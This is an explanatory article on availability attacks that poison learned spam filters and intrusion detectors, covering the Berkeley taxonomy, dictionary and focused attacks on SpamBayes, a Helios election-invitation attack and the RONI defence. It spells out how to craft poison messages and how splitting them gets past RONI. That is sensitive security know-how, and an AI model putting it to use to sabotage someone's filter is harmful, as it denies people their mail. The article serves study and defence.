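# Availability attacks that make learned filters unusable

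## What is an availability attack on a learned filter?

A learned filter is a program that learns from examples which messages, network traffic or requests to block or flag. Spam filters are the most familiar kind; others look for network intrusions or for viruses in files. An availability attack on one is an attempt to deny legitimate users a service, usually by making the filter block or flag harmless items. If that happens often enough, the owner may switch the filter off, and the attacker then no longer needs to evade it.

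A learned filter gets its rules from examples rather than from a person writing them by hand. For a spam filter, the owner supplies past messages sorted into spam and ham (legitimate email), and a learning algorithm estimates from them how strongly each word points to spam. To judge a new message, the filter combines the scores of its words and compares the result with a threshold. An intrusion detector may learn similarly from labelled attacks, or it may learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual.

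Learned filters usually have to be retrained because their data changes. Spam classifiers tend to get worse as spammers change their tactics, according to *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009), so their owners have to label new messages and train again. Harmless data also changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, notes that operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors because the plant's own signals drift over time.

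The new training data comes from the same messages that the filter screens, and outsiders write many of them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observe in *The security of machine learning* that anyone who knows an email address can send it a message, and that filters often train on every message available. An attacker can therefore poison the filter, which means influencing it by controlling some of its training data. The contamination rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues trace the weakness to an assumption, made by many learning methods, that the training data and the data they will later judge come from the same distribution. An attacker who writes some of either can easily make that assumption false.

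### What false alarms cost

A false positive is a harmless item that the filter blocks or flags. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks or flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that it catches.

Email users have long treated the two errors as unequal. The programmer Paul Graham, whose essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) inspired the scoring method of the open-source filter SpamBayes, estimated that for most users losing a legitimate message is at least ten times as bad as receiving a spam. In *How Intolerable Are False Positives In Spam Blocking?*, the technology columnist Seltzer (2003) argued that filters need to be nearly perfect for a practical reason. If a filter produces more than a trivial number of false positives, its user has to check the folder of blocked mail for real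 messages, which is much of the work the filter was supposed to save.

The web diary entry *Paul Graham, A Plan for Spam* (diary @ telent, 2002) explains why its writer stopped filtering spam. The inbox held about 20 spam messages for each real one, and deleting the spam by hand had become simpler than searching the spam folder for rare mistakes. This is a single anecdote, and no attacker was involved, but it shows that a user can abandon a filter even when most of its decisions are correct.

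False positives are a worse problem for intrusion detectors because attacks are so rare. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, and catches all 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless events, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take a person about 167 hours.

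Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this argument out for a small computer installation. The fallacy in the title is the common habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the thing tested for is. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / ( P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I) )

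Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records, so the probability P(I) that a record belongs to an intrusion is 0.00002. When intrusions are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the share falls only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 0.1%, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection.

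An attacker can use the same formula to work out what false-positive rate to aim for. Half of all alarms are false when the false-positive rate equals the rate of intrusions times the detection rate. At Axelsson's installation, the attacker would reach that point by getting the detector to flag one harmless record in 50,000. The attacker doesn't need to reduce the detector's ability to catch real intrusions.

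The claim that staff would ignore such a detector is less certain than the arithmetic. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

Spam filters fail in another way, since spam is common. If a filter receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, catches all the spam and has a false-positive rate of 10%, it blocks 1,100 messages, of which about 91% are spam. That would be excellent by Axelsson's measure, but the user has lost one legitimate message in ten. Barreno and colleagues ran three dictionary attacks on SpamBayes, and the weakest produced a false-positive rate of 10%, which they concluded "renders a spam filter unusable". They offer no study of users to support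 this judgement, though few people in business would disagree with it.

Filters become worthless at different error rates. The spam filter does so somewhere below 10%, while half of the alarms from Axelsson's detector are already false at 0.002%. An attacker has to cause far fewer errors to ruin a detector of rare events than to ruin a spam filter.

### A taxonomy of attacks

Most later work on the subject uses the vocabulary of a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed a first taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which the 2010 paper extended. The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes.

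The influence axis describes what the attacker can affect. A causative attack, now more commonly called "poisoning", changes what the filter learns through control over some of its training data. An exploratory attack sends inputs to the finished model without affecting its training. The security violation axis describes the damage. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter as false negatives, while an availability attack denies service, usually through false positives. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues regard all three axes as matters of degree, especially specificity.

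They illustrate the combinations of influence and violation with attacks on a spam filter:

| Combination | Spam example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Send harmless-looking messages that contain the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to pass the campaign | The filter must train on these messages before the campaign starts |
| Causative availability | Send spam that also contains ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | The filter must train on these messages |
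| Exploratory integrity | Disguise the telltale words of a spam message, or replace them with less common synonyms | Some sign of whether the disguise worked, and a message that still sells |
| Exploratory availability | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam campaign, so that bounces, vacation replies and angry answers bury the victim's real mail | Enough volume to get past filters that block bounces |

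The causative integrity attack works because a filter that only counts words ignores their order. Barreno and colleagues take the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and shuffle it into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter treats the two as the same message. If the user files the harmless version as ham, the filter learns to accept the advertisement.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker wants the poisoned messages to be labelled as spam. This is easier than getting spam labelled as ham, because the messages are spam. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on SpamBayes, describes attack messages that an unsuspecting user would probably label as spam. Careful labelling by hand is a real obstacle to passing off spam as ham, but it does not stop this attack, because labelling the messages correctly trains the filter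 on the attacker's vocabulary.

The forged-sender example does not fit its row well. The replies that flood the inbox are not spam, so a filter that lets them through is working as designed, even though the inbox has become useless. Barreno and colleagues thought exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training will find easier ways to do it.

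The taxonomy also has a formal version, a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f = H(X). The classifier then labels a set E of new items, and the defender incurs a loss C(x, f(x), y) for each item x whose true class is y. An exploratory attacker influences only E, while a causative attacker also influences X and therefore f. In an integrity attack, C is high for harmful items that f lets through, while in an availability attack it is high for harmless items that f blocks. A targeted attack concentrates the loss on a few items.

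In this game, the causative availability attacker can leave E unchanged. The victim's colleagues and customers supply the legitimate mail, and the mis-trained filter keeps blocking it long after the attacker has stopped sending anything.

### Why anyone would do it

Barreno and colleagues give two motives for such an attack. A spammer may want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user is likely to disable it and then see the spammer's advertisements. An unscrupulous business owner may want to stop a rival from receiving email orders. Barreno and colleagues also imagine a merchant using the same method to make an intrusion detector block customers trying to reach a competitor's web shop.

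These motives require different attacks. The spammer needs the filter to make errors on a broad class of mail, and needs the user to notice them, because a user who doesn't know that messages are being lost has no reason to turn the filter off. The business owner needs a narrow failure that nobody notices. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), built both kinds of attack against SpamBayes and made the filter useless while controlling only 1% of the training messages.

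The spammer denies service in order to get spam delivered. Once the filter is off, every spam message gets through, whereas an integrity attack would get them through one at a time. The same principle applies to burglar alarms. Axelsson cites a 1948 work that advises intruders to tackle an alarm system during a site's normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax. A network intruder would gain just as much from a detector that its operators have learned to ignore as from one that has been switched off.

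### Three meanings of "availability"

Researchers use the word for at least three kinds of damage, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The Berkeley group uses "availability attack" to mean an attack that reduces the availability of legitimate items. *Availability Attack Case Study* follows this usage and describes causative availability attacks as producing unacceptably high false-positive rates.

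Outside the Berkeley scheme, an availability attack is one that lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs. NIST (2024), the previous edition of the agency's taxonomy, defined it as an indiscriminate attack that tries to break down the performance of the model in use. An attack can fit one definition and not the other. In the diarist's inbox, which has 20 spam messages for each real one, a filter that blocks everything is right 20 times out of 21, an accuracy of 95%, but its user never receives a letter. Blocking nothing would lose no mail but bring accuracy below 5%, so an attacker trying to minimise accuracy would do best by letting the spam in, which is an integrity attack in the Berkeley scheme. Overall accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a poisoned filter has become unusable in the Berkeley sense.

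In the remaining meaning, the attack exhausts computing time or energy. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey attacks that make a model run slowly or use more computation, sometimes without changing its answer. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks mostly rely on volume, but here a single input of normal size can make the model do disproportionate work, so limits on the number or size of requests may not catch it. Filters have this weakness too. Barreno and colleagues suggest flooding a spam filter with pictures, which take much longer to analyse than text, until it delays or even blocks other mail. The diarist first removed the filter SpamAssassin after a milder, accidental overload, when 200 messages reached the computer at once.

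The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, has a definition broad enough to cover all of these. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability breakdown" for deliberate interference with an AI system that disrupts other people's or processes' "timely and reliable access to its services". The attack may take place during training or after deployment. The 2025 wording defines the attack by its effect on the people who depend on the system, whereas the 2024 wording defined it by its effect on the model's performance.

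When discussing poisoning, though, Vassilev and colleagues keep the older idea. They describe availability poisoning as typically degrading a model on all samples, and count targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. An attack that trains a filter to block one rival's orders fits their general definition of an availability breakdown, but would be an integrity violation under their classification of poisoning. Barreno and colleagues would call it a targeted availability attack.

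Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues classify one attack on detectors in industrial plants as an availability attack, although the Berkeley scheme would classify it as an integrity attack because it causes false negatives. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that the detector later misses real attacks. The same disagreement arises over chaff, the extra traffic that attackers inject to distort what a network detector learns as normal.

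## How do dictionary words make a spam filter block legitimate mail?

By 2004 spammers often padded their messages with harmless words, a trick called "Bayes poison" after the Bayesian statistics behind most learned spam filters. They hoped the harmless words would outweigh the suspicious ones and get the message past the filter. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, studied what happens when users report padded messages as spam and their filters learn from them.

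In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) called integrity attacks on spam filters "type I" and poisoning attacks on availability "type II". After reviewing the published experiments, Graham-Cumming advised retraining filters regularly. That helps against type I attacks, but type II attacks cause their damage through retraining.

### Common words in every spam message

Stern and colleagues used Ling-spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and a list of the 1,000 most common English words. Of these words, 982 already occurred in the collection, where they made up 43% of the text. They added two random words from the list to the subject line of every spam message and 100 to its body. They then trained and tested a naive Bayes classifier, a simple learning method that treats each word as separate evidence, with and without the added words.

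Precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% when the classifier used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% when it used only the most informative words. Given the size of the collection, these figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 9.8% with every word and from about 1.2% to 3.7% with only the most informative words.

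The classifier also caught slightly more spam, 100% instead of 99.6%, because the added words had become signs of spam. Stern and colleagues compared the big spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since the attack needs all of them to pad their messages, but any one who stops will get more mail delivered than the others. They also expected filters with a long history of clean training data to change very slowly, and they did not consider the attack an immediate danger. A talk by the open-source filter project SpamAssassin (2004), however, listed it as an attack that works if the spammer can make users train on the messages.

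In this experiment the attacker controlled all of the spam, about 17% of the training messages. Nelson, Barreno and their colleagues at Berkeley later succeeded with 1% by putting far more words into each message. Mason (2008), who wrote the earlier report with two others, described the Berkeley method to the SpamBayes mailing list in *interesting paper* as "loading spams with huge dictionaries in order to increase false positive frequencies".

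### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, such as words, parts of web addresses and pieces of the header. It records whether each token occurs in the message, but not how often. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) sets out the remaining four steps of the calculation in full.

The filter first gives each token w a raw score. Let r_S(w) be the share of the spam in the training set that contains w, and r_H(w) the share of the ham that does. Then

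P(w) = r_S(w) / ( r_S(w) + r_H(w) )

A token found only in legitimate mail scores 0, one found only in spam scores 1, and one equally common in both scores 0.5.

The second step smooths the raw score, so that the filter doesn't jump to conclusions about a token it has rarely seen. With N(w) for the number of training messages that contain w,

f(w) = ( s × x + N(w) × P(w) ) / ( s + N(w) )

Here x is a neutral starting score, 0.5 by default, and s is its weight, which Nelson gives as 1. A token that has appeared only once, in a spam message, therefore gets 0.75 instead of 1.

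Next, the filter picks out the most informative tokens in the new message. It takes at most 150, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6.

Finally it combines the chosen scores by Fisher's method, a technique for merging the results of independent statistical tests. If n is the number of chosen tokens and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, then

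S = 1 − F( −2 × Σ ln f(w) )

H = 1 − F( −2 × Σ ln (1 − f(w)) )

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

When most of the scores are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, so S is close to 1, H is close to 0 and the message score I is close to 1. When most are close to 0, the reverse happens. When the evidence conflicts, S and H are similar and I is near 0.5.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. An email program may leave unsure messages in the inbox, move them to the spam folder or give them their own folder, but in each case the user has to sort them by hand. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider an unsure label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a spam label, and their main results count both as misclassifications. Some of the mail counted as misclassified in the percentages below may thus still be in the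 inbox.

### What 101 attack messages change

Suppose a user has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing a whole dictionary, and the user correctly marks them as spam. The training set now has 5,101 spam messages, and every word in the dictionary appears in at least 101 of them.

Take a word that had appeared in 20 ham messages and no spam. Its raw score was 0. The word now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages (1.98%) and in 20 of 5,000 ham messages (0.40%), so its raw score is 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.40), or about 0.83. A word that used to be good evidence of legitimate mail has become fairly strong evidence of spam. A more common word resists much better:

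| Earlier appearances of the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | No score (0.5 after smoothing) | 1.00 |
| 2 ham, no spam | 0 | 0.98 |
| 20 ham, no spam | 0 | 0.83 |
| 500 ham, 10 spam | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A word's raw score compares the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail (ham) that does. The attack messages are only 1% of the training set but about 2% of the spam, and each one contains every dictionary word. A word that had never appeared in spam therefore now appears in about 2% of it. If less than 2% of the user's ham contains that word, its score rises above 0.5, meaning it is more typical of spam than of ham. The word with 500 appearances is in 10% of the ham, so its score stays below 0.5.

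The attack works through rare words because the filter has so little evidence about them. Smoothing doesn't help much, since it is meant for words that appear once or twice by chance, and the attacker makes each word appear 101 times. Even after smoothing, a word that the filter had never seen before the attack gets a spam score of 0.995.

One rare word would not matter, but several can change how the filter labels a message. Suppose a legitimate message has ten informative words, six like the word with 20 appearances and four like the word with 500. The attack raises the message's score I from practically 0 to 0.71, and SpamBayes labels it unsure. If eight of the ten words are of the rarer kind, the score after the attack is 0.94 and the message goes to the spam folder.

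In the earlier attack, Stern and colleagues put each of their 1,000 words into roughly a tenth of all spam. The Berkeley dictionary attack puts each word into only 2% of the spam, but it uses about 90,000 words, including many that the filter has little data on. The attacker still faces a trade-off because, as Nelson points out, the rarest words are the easiest to corrupt but also the least likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

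### Why the attacker includes every word

Nelson and colleagues derive the dictionary attack from an optimisation problem. Let a be the attack message, written as a list that records for each possible word whether it is included. Let m be the next legitimate message, and let p hold the attacker's beliefs about it, as a probability for each word that m will contain it. The attacker wants to choose a so as to maximise the expected score of m after the filter has trained on a:

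max over a of E[ I_a(m) ], with m drawn from p

The best attack message contains every possible word. Putting one word into the message doesn't change the score of any other word, and the message score I never falls when the score of one of its tokens rises. Adding a word to the attack therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include every possible word in the attack emails, and a dictionary of the victim's language is a practical approximation. In a focused attack, the attacker knows the exact wording of the next message and can leave out all other words without weakening the attack. Most attackers would know something in between, such as the jargon of the victim's trade. Nelson and colleagues left the best attack of limited size for that case to future work.

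The second observation is not quite true of SpamBayes, and Nelson later corrected it. The filter ignores tokens with scores near 0.5 and uses at most 150, so a rising score can bring a token into the calculation or push another out. Suppose a message has one informative word, with a score of 0.99, so the message score is also 0.99. If a second word's score rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the filter starts to count it, and this weaker evidence lowers the message score to 0.94. Sending every word is therefore optimal only for a simplified version of the problem. Solving the exact version would require the attacker to know the future messages, and even then it is a hard combinatorial problem. The exception matters little in practice, because sending every word still blocks nearly everything.

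### How much legitimate mail the filter blocked

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spam messages and is built around emails from the energy company Enron. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages in amounts from 0.1% to 10%. They then trained SpamBayes on these inboxes and tested it on messages they had held back.

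The experiments compared three attack vocabularies. The optimal attack used simulated messages containing every possible token, which no real email could hold. The Aspell attack used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. The Usenet attack used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to internet discussion groups.

With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of the ham. Nelson's fuller account gives 37%, compared with 18% for the Aspell attack and 96% for the optimal attack. The Usenet attack did better than Aspell with fewer words because its list includes slang and common misspellings, which people use in email but dictionaries leave out. The Usenet list covered about 26,600 of the tokens in the TREC corpus, while the Aspell list covered about 16,100. Even the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words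 caused SpamBayes to misclassify 19% of the ham, slightly more than the Aspell list, which is four times as long.

Barreno and colleagues later reported a run on much smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, so the attacker needed only about ten messages. They separated the spam labels from the unsure ones:

| Attack | Ham misclassified, 10,000-message inbox (Nelson) | Ham labelled spam, 1,000-message inbox (Barreno and colleagues) | Ham labelled unsure, same inbox | Spam labelled spam, same inbox |
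|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Aspell | 18% | 12% | 23% | 98% |
| Usenet | 37% | 24% | 29% | 99% |
| Optimal | 96% | 83% | 12% | 100% |

Both dictionary attacks did considerably more harm in the small inboxes. The figures don't isolate the effect of inbox size, because the two experiments also divided their messages into training and test sets differently. A filter with less training data has less evidence about most words, which may explain the difference, but Nelson found that the size of the training set made little difference between 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

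The last column matches what Stern and colleagues had found on a smaller scale. SpamBayes labelled 80% of the spam correctly before the attack and at least 98% after it. If half of the mail is spam, the Aspell attack lowers overall accuracy only from about 88% to 82%, even though the user can no longer rely on the filter for a third of the legitimate mail. A spammer who wants the user to switch the filter off has to accept that less spam will get through until then.

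The 1% contamination rate also understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages, 2% of the total, contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original inbox in the Usenet version and 7 times as many in the Aspell version. The attacker had therefore written more than 85% of the training text. These figures imply that an ordinary message had fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack message was more than 300 times as long.

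Such messages should be easy to spot, because fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens. The owner of a filter could refuse to train on anything longer. Nelson replies that the corpus lacks many of the original attachments, which makes real mail look shorter than it is, and that an attacker can split the dictionary over several messages. Both points are correct, but splitting takes many more messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, one copy of the Usenet list takes 18 messages, and 101 copies take 1,818. The attacker would then need to control about 15% of the training set instead of 1%, and each word would still appear in only about 1.5% of the spam. For the 25,000-word list, 101 copies would take 505 messages, or just under 5% of the training set. So a length limit doesn't stop the attack, but the attacker needs much more than 1% of the training set to deliver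 the same number of copies.

The attack also depends on how the user trains the filter. Nelson and colleagues assume that the user retrains regularly, for example weekly, and that the attack messages are always included in the training data. But some users retrain only on the filter's mistakes. An attack message would then enter the training data only if the filter labeled it ham or unsure and the user corrected it. Nelson and colleagues think an attacker may be able to write messages that get these labels, but this would become harder as the attack went on, because each correction makes the next attack message look more like spam to the filter.

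Other filters, including Bogofilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, use the same scoring method, so they probably share the weakness. SpamAssassin also relies on rules written by hand, which the attacker's messages can't retrain. Nelson thinks these rules might weaken the attack or stop it.

### Blocking one particular message

A dictionary attack is easy to notice because the user starts losing mail from everyone. A focused attack instead targets a single message or a narrow group of messages. The idea predates the Berkeley experiments by years. Boing Boing (2004) reported computer scientist Ed Felten's suggestion that a big spammer could insert a chosen word into its messages. Once users had marked these as spam, their filters would treat that word as a sign of spam in legitimate messages too.

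Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival company, its products and its employees. If bids follow a standard template, the contractor can also copy much of the wording. The attack messages can be of ordinary length, so a size limit won't catch them. Names of people and products are missing from dictionaries, and they are rare enough that a few messages can corrupt their spam scores.

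The attacker will seldom know the whole text, so the experiments varied the share of the target's tokens that the attacker guessed correctly. Barreno and colleagues give these results for 35 target messages, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and 1% contamination:

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
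| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses 30% of the tokens can keep most target messages from being labelled ham, but the filter labels nearly all of these unsure, so a careful user might still find them. To get a message into the spam folder at all reliably, the attacker has to know most of its text in advance.

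A partial guess can work because the scores of the guessed tokens rise a lot, while those of the others fall only slightly. They fall because each attack message adds to the total number of spam messages, so a token that the attacker left out appears in a smaller share of the spam. In the example with 101 attack messages, a word with 20 appearances in ham and 5 in spam would go from a raw score of 0.200 to about 0.84 if the attacker included it, or to 0.197 if the attacker omitted it.

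Published figures for this attack vary more than those for the dictionary attack. In the original 2008 experiment, 100 attack messages sent to an inbox of 5,000 changed the label of 32% of the targets when the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each token. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports nearly 100% for the same number of messages and inbox size when the attacker knew half of the tokens. Nelson's 2010 account gives a figure of over 90% for 101 messages in an inbox of 10,000.

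Nelson explains that the later experiments, unlike the earlier ones, gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's tokens rather than a separate chance at each one, and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. Nelson considers this a more accurate picture of the attack, and it may be. But the higher figures are therefore little evidence of how the attack affects short messages, which make up a good deal of everyday email.

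Testing whether each new training message makes the filter less accurate is a good defence against dictionary attacks. It doesn't stop the focused attack, because a message that harms only one future email has little effect on the measured accuracy.

### Blocking election invitations

Attackers can know nearly all of a message in advance if a computer writes it from a public template. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried this with Helios, an online voting system that emails each voter an invitation containing the web address, voter ID and password they need to vote. Helios lets voters verify that it has counted their votes correctly, but it doesn't follow up when someone doesn't vote, so a lost invitation could easily go unnoticed.

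The researchers trained Bogofilter on 11,000 messages from a version of the Enron collection with added spam. They then wrote 50 attack messages by alternating words from the Helios templates with words typical of spam. Each had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios message. After training the filter on each attack message, they checked how it scored 12 genuine messages from four made-up elections.

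The scores rose sharply after only a few attack messages. By default, Bogofilter classifies a message as spam only when its spam probability is at least 99%. Some genuine messages reached that threshold after fewer than 50 attack messages, even when the researchers trained the filter on the full collection. Fifty messages are less than 0.5% of a training set of 11,000. This attack did not need enormous messages as the dictionary attack did, so the low contamination rate is a fairer measure of the effort involved.

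Jonker and colleagues present this as a test of feasibility. It assumes that the user marks every attack message as spam, doesn't wonder why no invitation has come and never looks in the spam folder. The user may not have to mark every message, because Bogofilter has an optional setting that makes it train on its own decisions. Once it recognises the attack messages as spam, it keeps learning from them without the user's help. The simplest protection is to put the election's address on a list of approved senders, which overrides whatever the filter has learned. Election officials can also tell voters through another channel, such as a text message, that the invitations have gone out.

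A filter shared by many people would be a more tempting target. Large email providers may train their filters on the spam reports of all their users, so an attacker could open an account, send the attack messages to it and report them as spam, without any voter receiving a suspicious message. Jonker and colleagues did not try this on Gmail, because real elections use Helios and the experiment might have trained Gmail to block genuine invitations.

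## Can a filter reject poisoned messages before learning from them?

A dictionary attack does no harm until the filter trains on the attacker's messages, so the owner could check new messages first and leave out any that would make the filter worse. Researchers call this data sanitisation. One such check stopped every dictionary message in the original experiments, but it needs clean data to start from. Attackers who know how a check works can also often design poisoned messages that pass it.

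### Testing the effect of each message

Nelson and colleagues proposed a check called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, in the same 2008 paper as the dictionary attack. It ignores what a message looks like and measures what happens when the filter learns from it. Barreno and colleagues tested a fuller version in 2010, which works as follows:

1. Take a set of labelled messages that is free of poison, and set some of them aside for calibration (50 messages, half of them spam).
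2. From the rest, draw several random pairs of small sets, each pair with a training set T and a quiz set Q (three pairs, with 100 messages in each set).
3. For each pair, train one filter on T and another on T plus the candidate message m.
4. Count how many ham messages in Q each filter labels correctly, and average the difference over the pairs. Do the same for spam.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each calibration message in place of m, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
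6. Reject m if its effect on either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

If h(T, Q) is the number of ham messages in Q that a filter trained on T labels correctly, the effect of m on ham is

Δ(m) = average over all pairs of [ h(T + m, Q) − h(T, Q) ]

RONI rejects m if Δ(m) < median − 3σ, where the median and the standard deviation σ come from the calibration messages.

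The training sets are small so that a single message can make a measurable difference. In an inbox of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, one dictionary message raises the smoothed score of a word that has appeared in 20 ham messages from 0.02 to 0.07. The 2008 experiment used training sets of 20 messages, half of them spam. In a set that small, a word that has appeared in one ham message has a score of 0.25, and one dictionary message raises it to 0.48, which is so close to neutral that SpamBayes ignores the word.

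Nelson and colleagues tested this early version on seven variants of the dictionary attack and 120 ordinary spam messages, using quiz sets of 50 messages. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between the two figures would have separated them perfectly. The gap is not very wide, though, because about 25 of the 50 quiz messages were ham, and the worst of the ordinary spam lowered the number classified correctly by nearly a fifth of that total.

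In the larger 2010 test, RONI again rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list it came from. The effect of each was more than five standard deviations from the median. RONI also rejected some harmless training data: 2.8% of the ordinary ham and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. Barreno and colleagues then retrained SpamBayes on the messages that were left:

| Training data | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
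|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| No attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |
| Usenet attack, no RONI | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Usenet attack, RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |

Even when nobody is attacking, RONI nearly doubles the share of legitimate mail that the filter misclassifies, from 2.5% to 4.9%. That is far below the 53% that the Usenet attack causes, but the owner has to deal with the extra errors every day. The filter also recognised more spam after RONI had removed some of its training data. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good.

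### What RONI misses and what it costs

RONI is much weaker against the focused attack, which barely affects the quiz results. When the attacker guessed 10% of the target's tokens, RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages, and when the attacker knew the whole text, it rejected 25%. Most targets still failed to reach the inbox as ham once the attacker knew at least 30% of the text:

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labelled ham, no RONI | Labelled ham, RONI | Labelled spam, no RONI | Labelled spam, RONI |
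|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

With the full text, RONI rejected a quarter of the attack messages and protected about a fifth of the targets. A likely explanation is that attack messages for the same target contain the same words, so RONI tends to reject nearly all or nearly none of them. A target would then be safe only if it happens to resemble the quiz messages.

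The check also increased training time about a hundredfold in the experiments, although Barreno and colleagues had not optimised the code or run the tests in parallel. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing many samples and for not specifying how to choose the subsets of data, which can affect how much poison it finds and how many harmless examples it rejects.

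RONI may also make the filter slower to learn about new spam. When spammers change their tactics, the new messages may resemble ham more than the old spam did. Training on them could then make the filter misclassify some ham at first, so RONI might reject the examples that the filter needs. Barreno and colleagues raise this possibility but say it is hard to quantify.

RONI's most serious limitation is that it needs a clean set of messages to start from. If the starting set already contains dictionary messages, the filter mislabels much of the ham before it has seen the candidate. Another dictionary message then causes fewer new errors, so it appears less harmful than it is. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) argues that RONI is impractical in this situation because the owner would have to compare an enormous number of ways to divide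 the spam into clean and poisoned messages.

An owner could have people check a starting set by hand. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that anyone who can collect a large trusted set can train on that alone. RONI is therefore useful only if a small trusted set is enough. They considered this an open question, since a check based on a small set may also reject good data that looks different from that set.

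### Messages that do harm only in combination

RONI tests one message at a time, so it can miss messages that do harm only in combination. Suppose a legitimate quiz message has ten informative words, each of which has appeared in one of 50 ham training messages and none of 50 spam messages. SpamBayes gives it a score of 0.06, well within the ham range. Training on a dictionary message that contains all ten words would make them neutral and raise the score to 0.5, which SpamBayes labels unsure.

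Now suppose the attacker puts five of the words in one message and five in another. Either message alone raises the score only to 0.10. The filter still labels the quiz message ham, so RONI detects no harm and accepts both attack messages. Training on both raises the score to 0.5.

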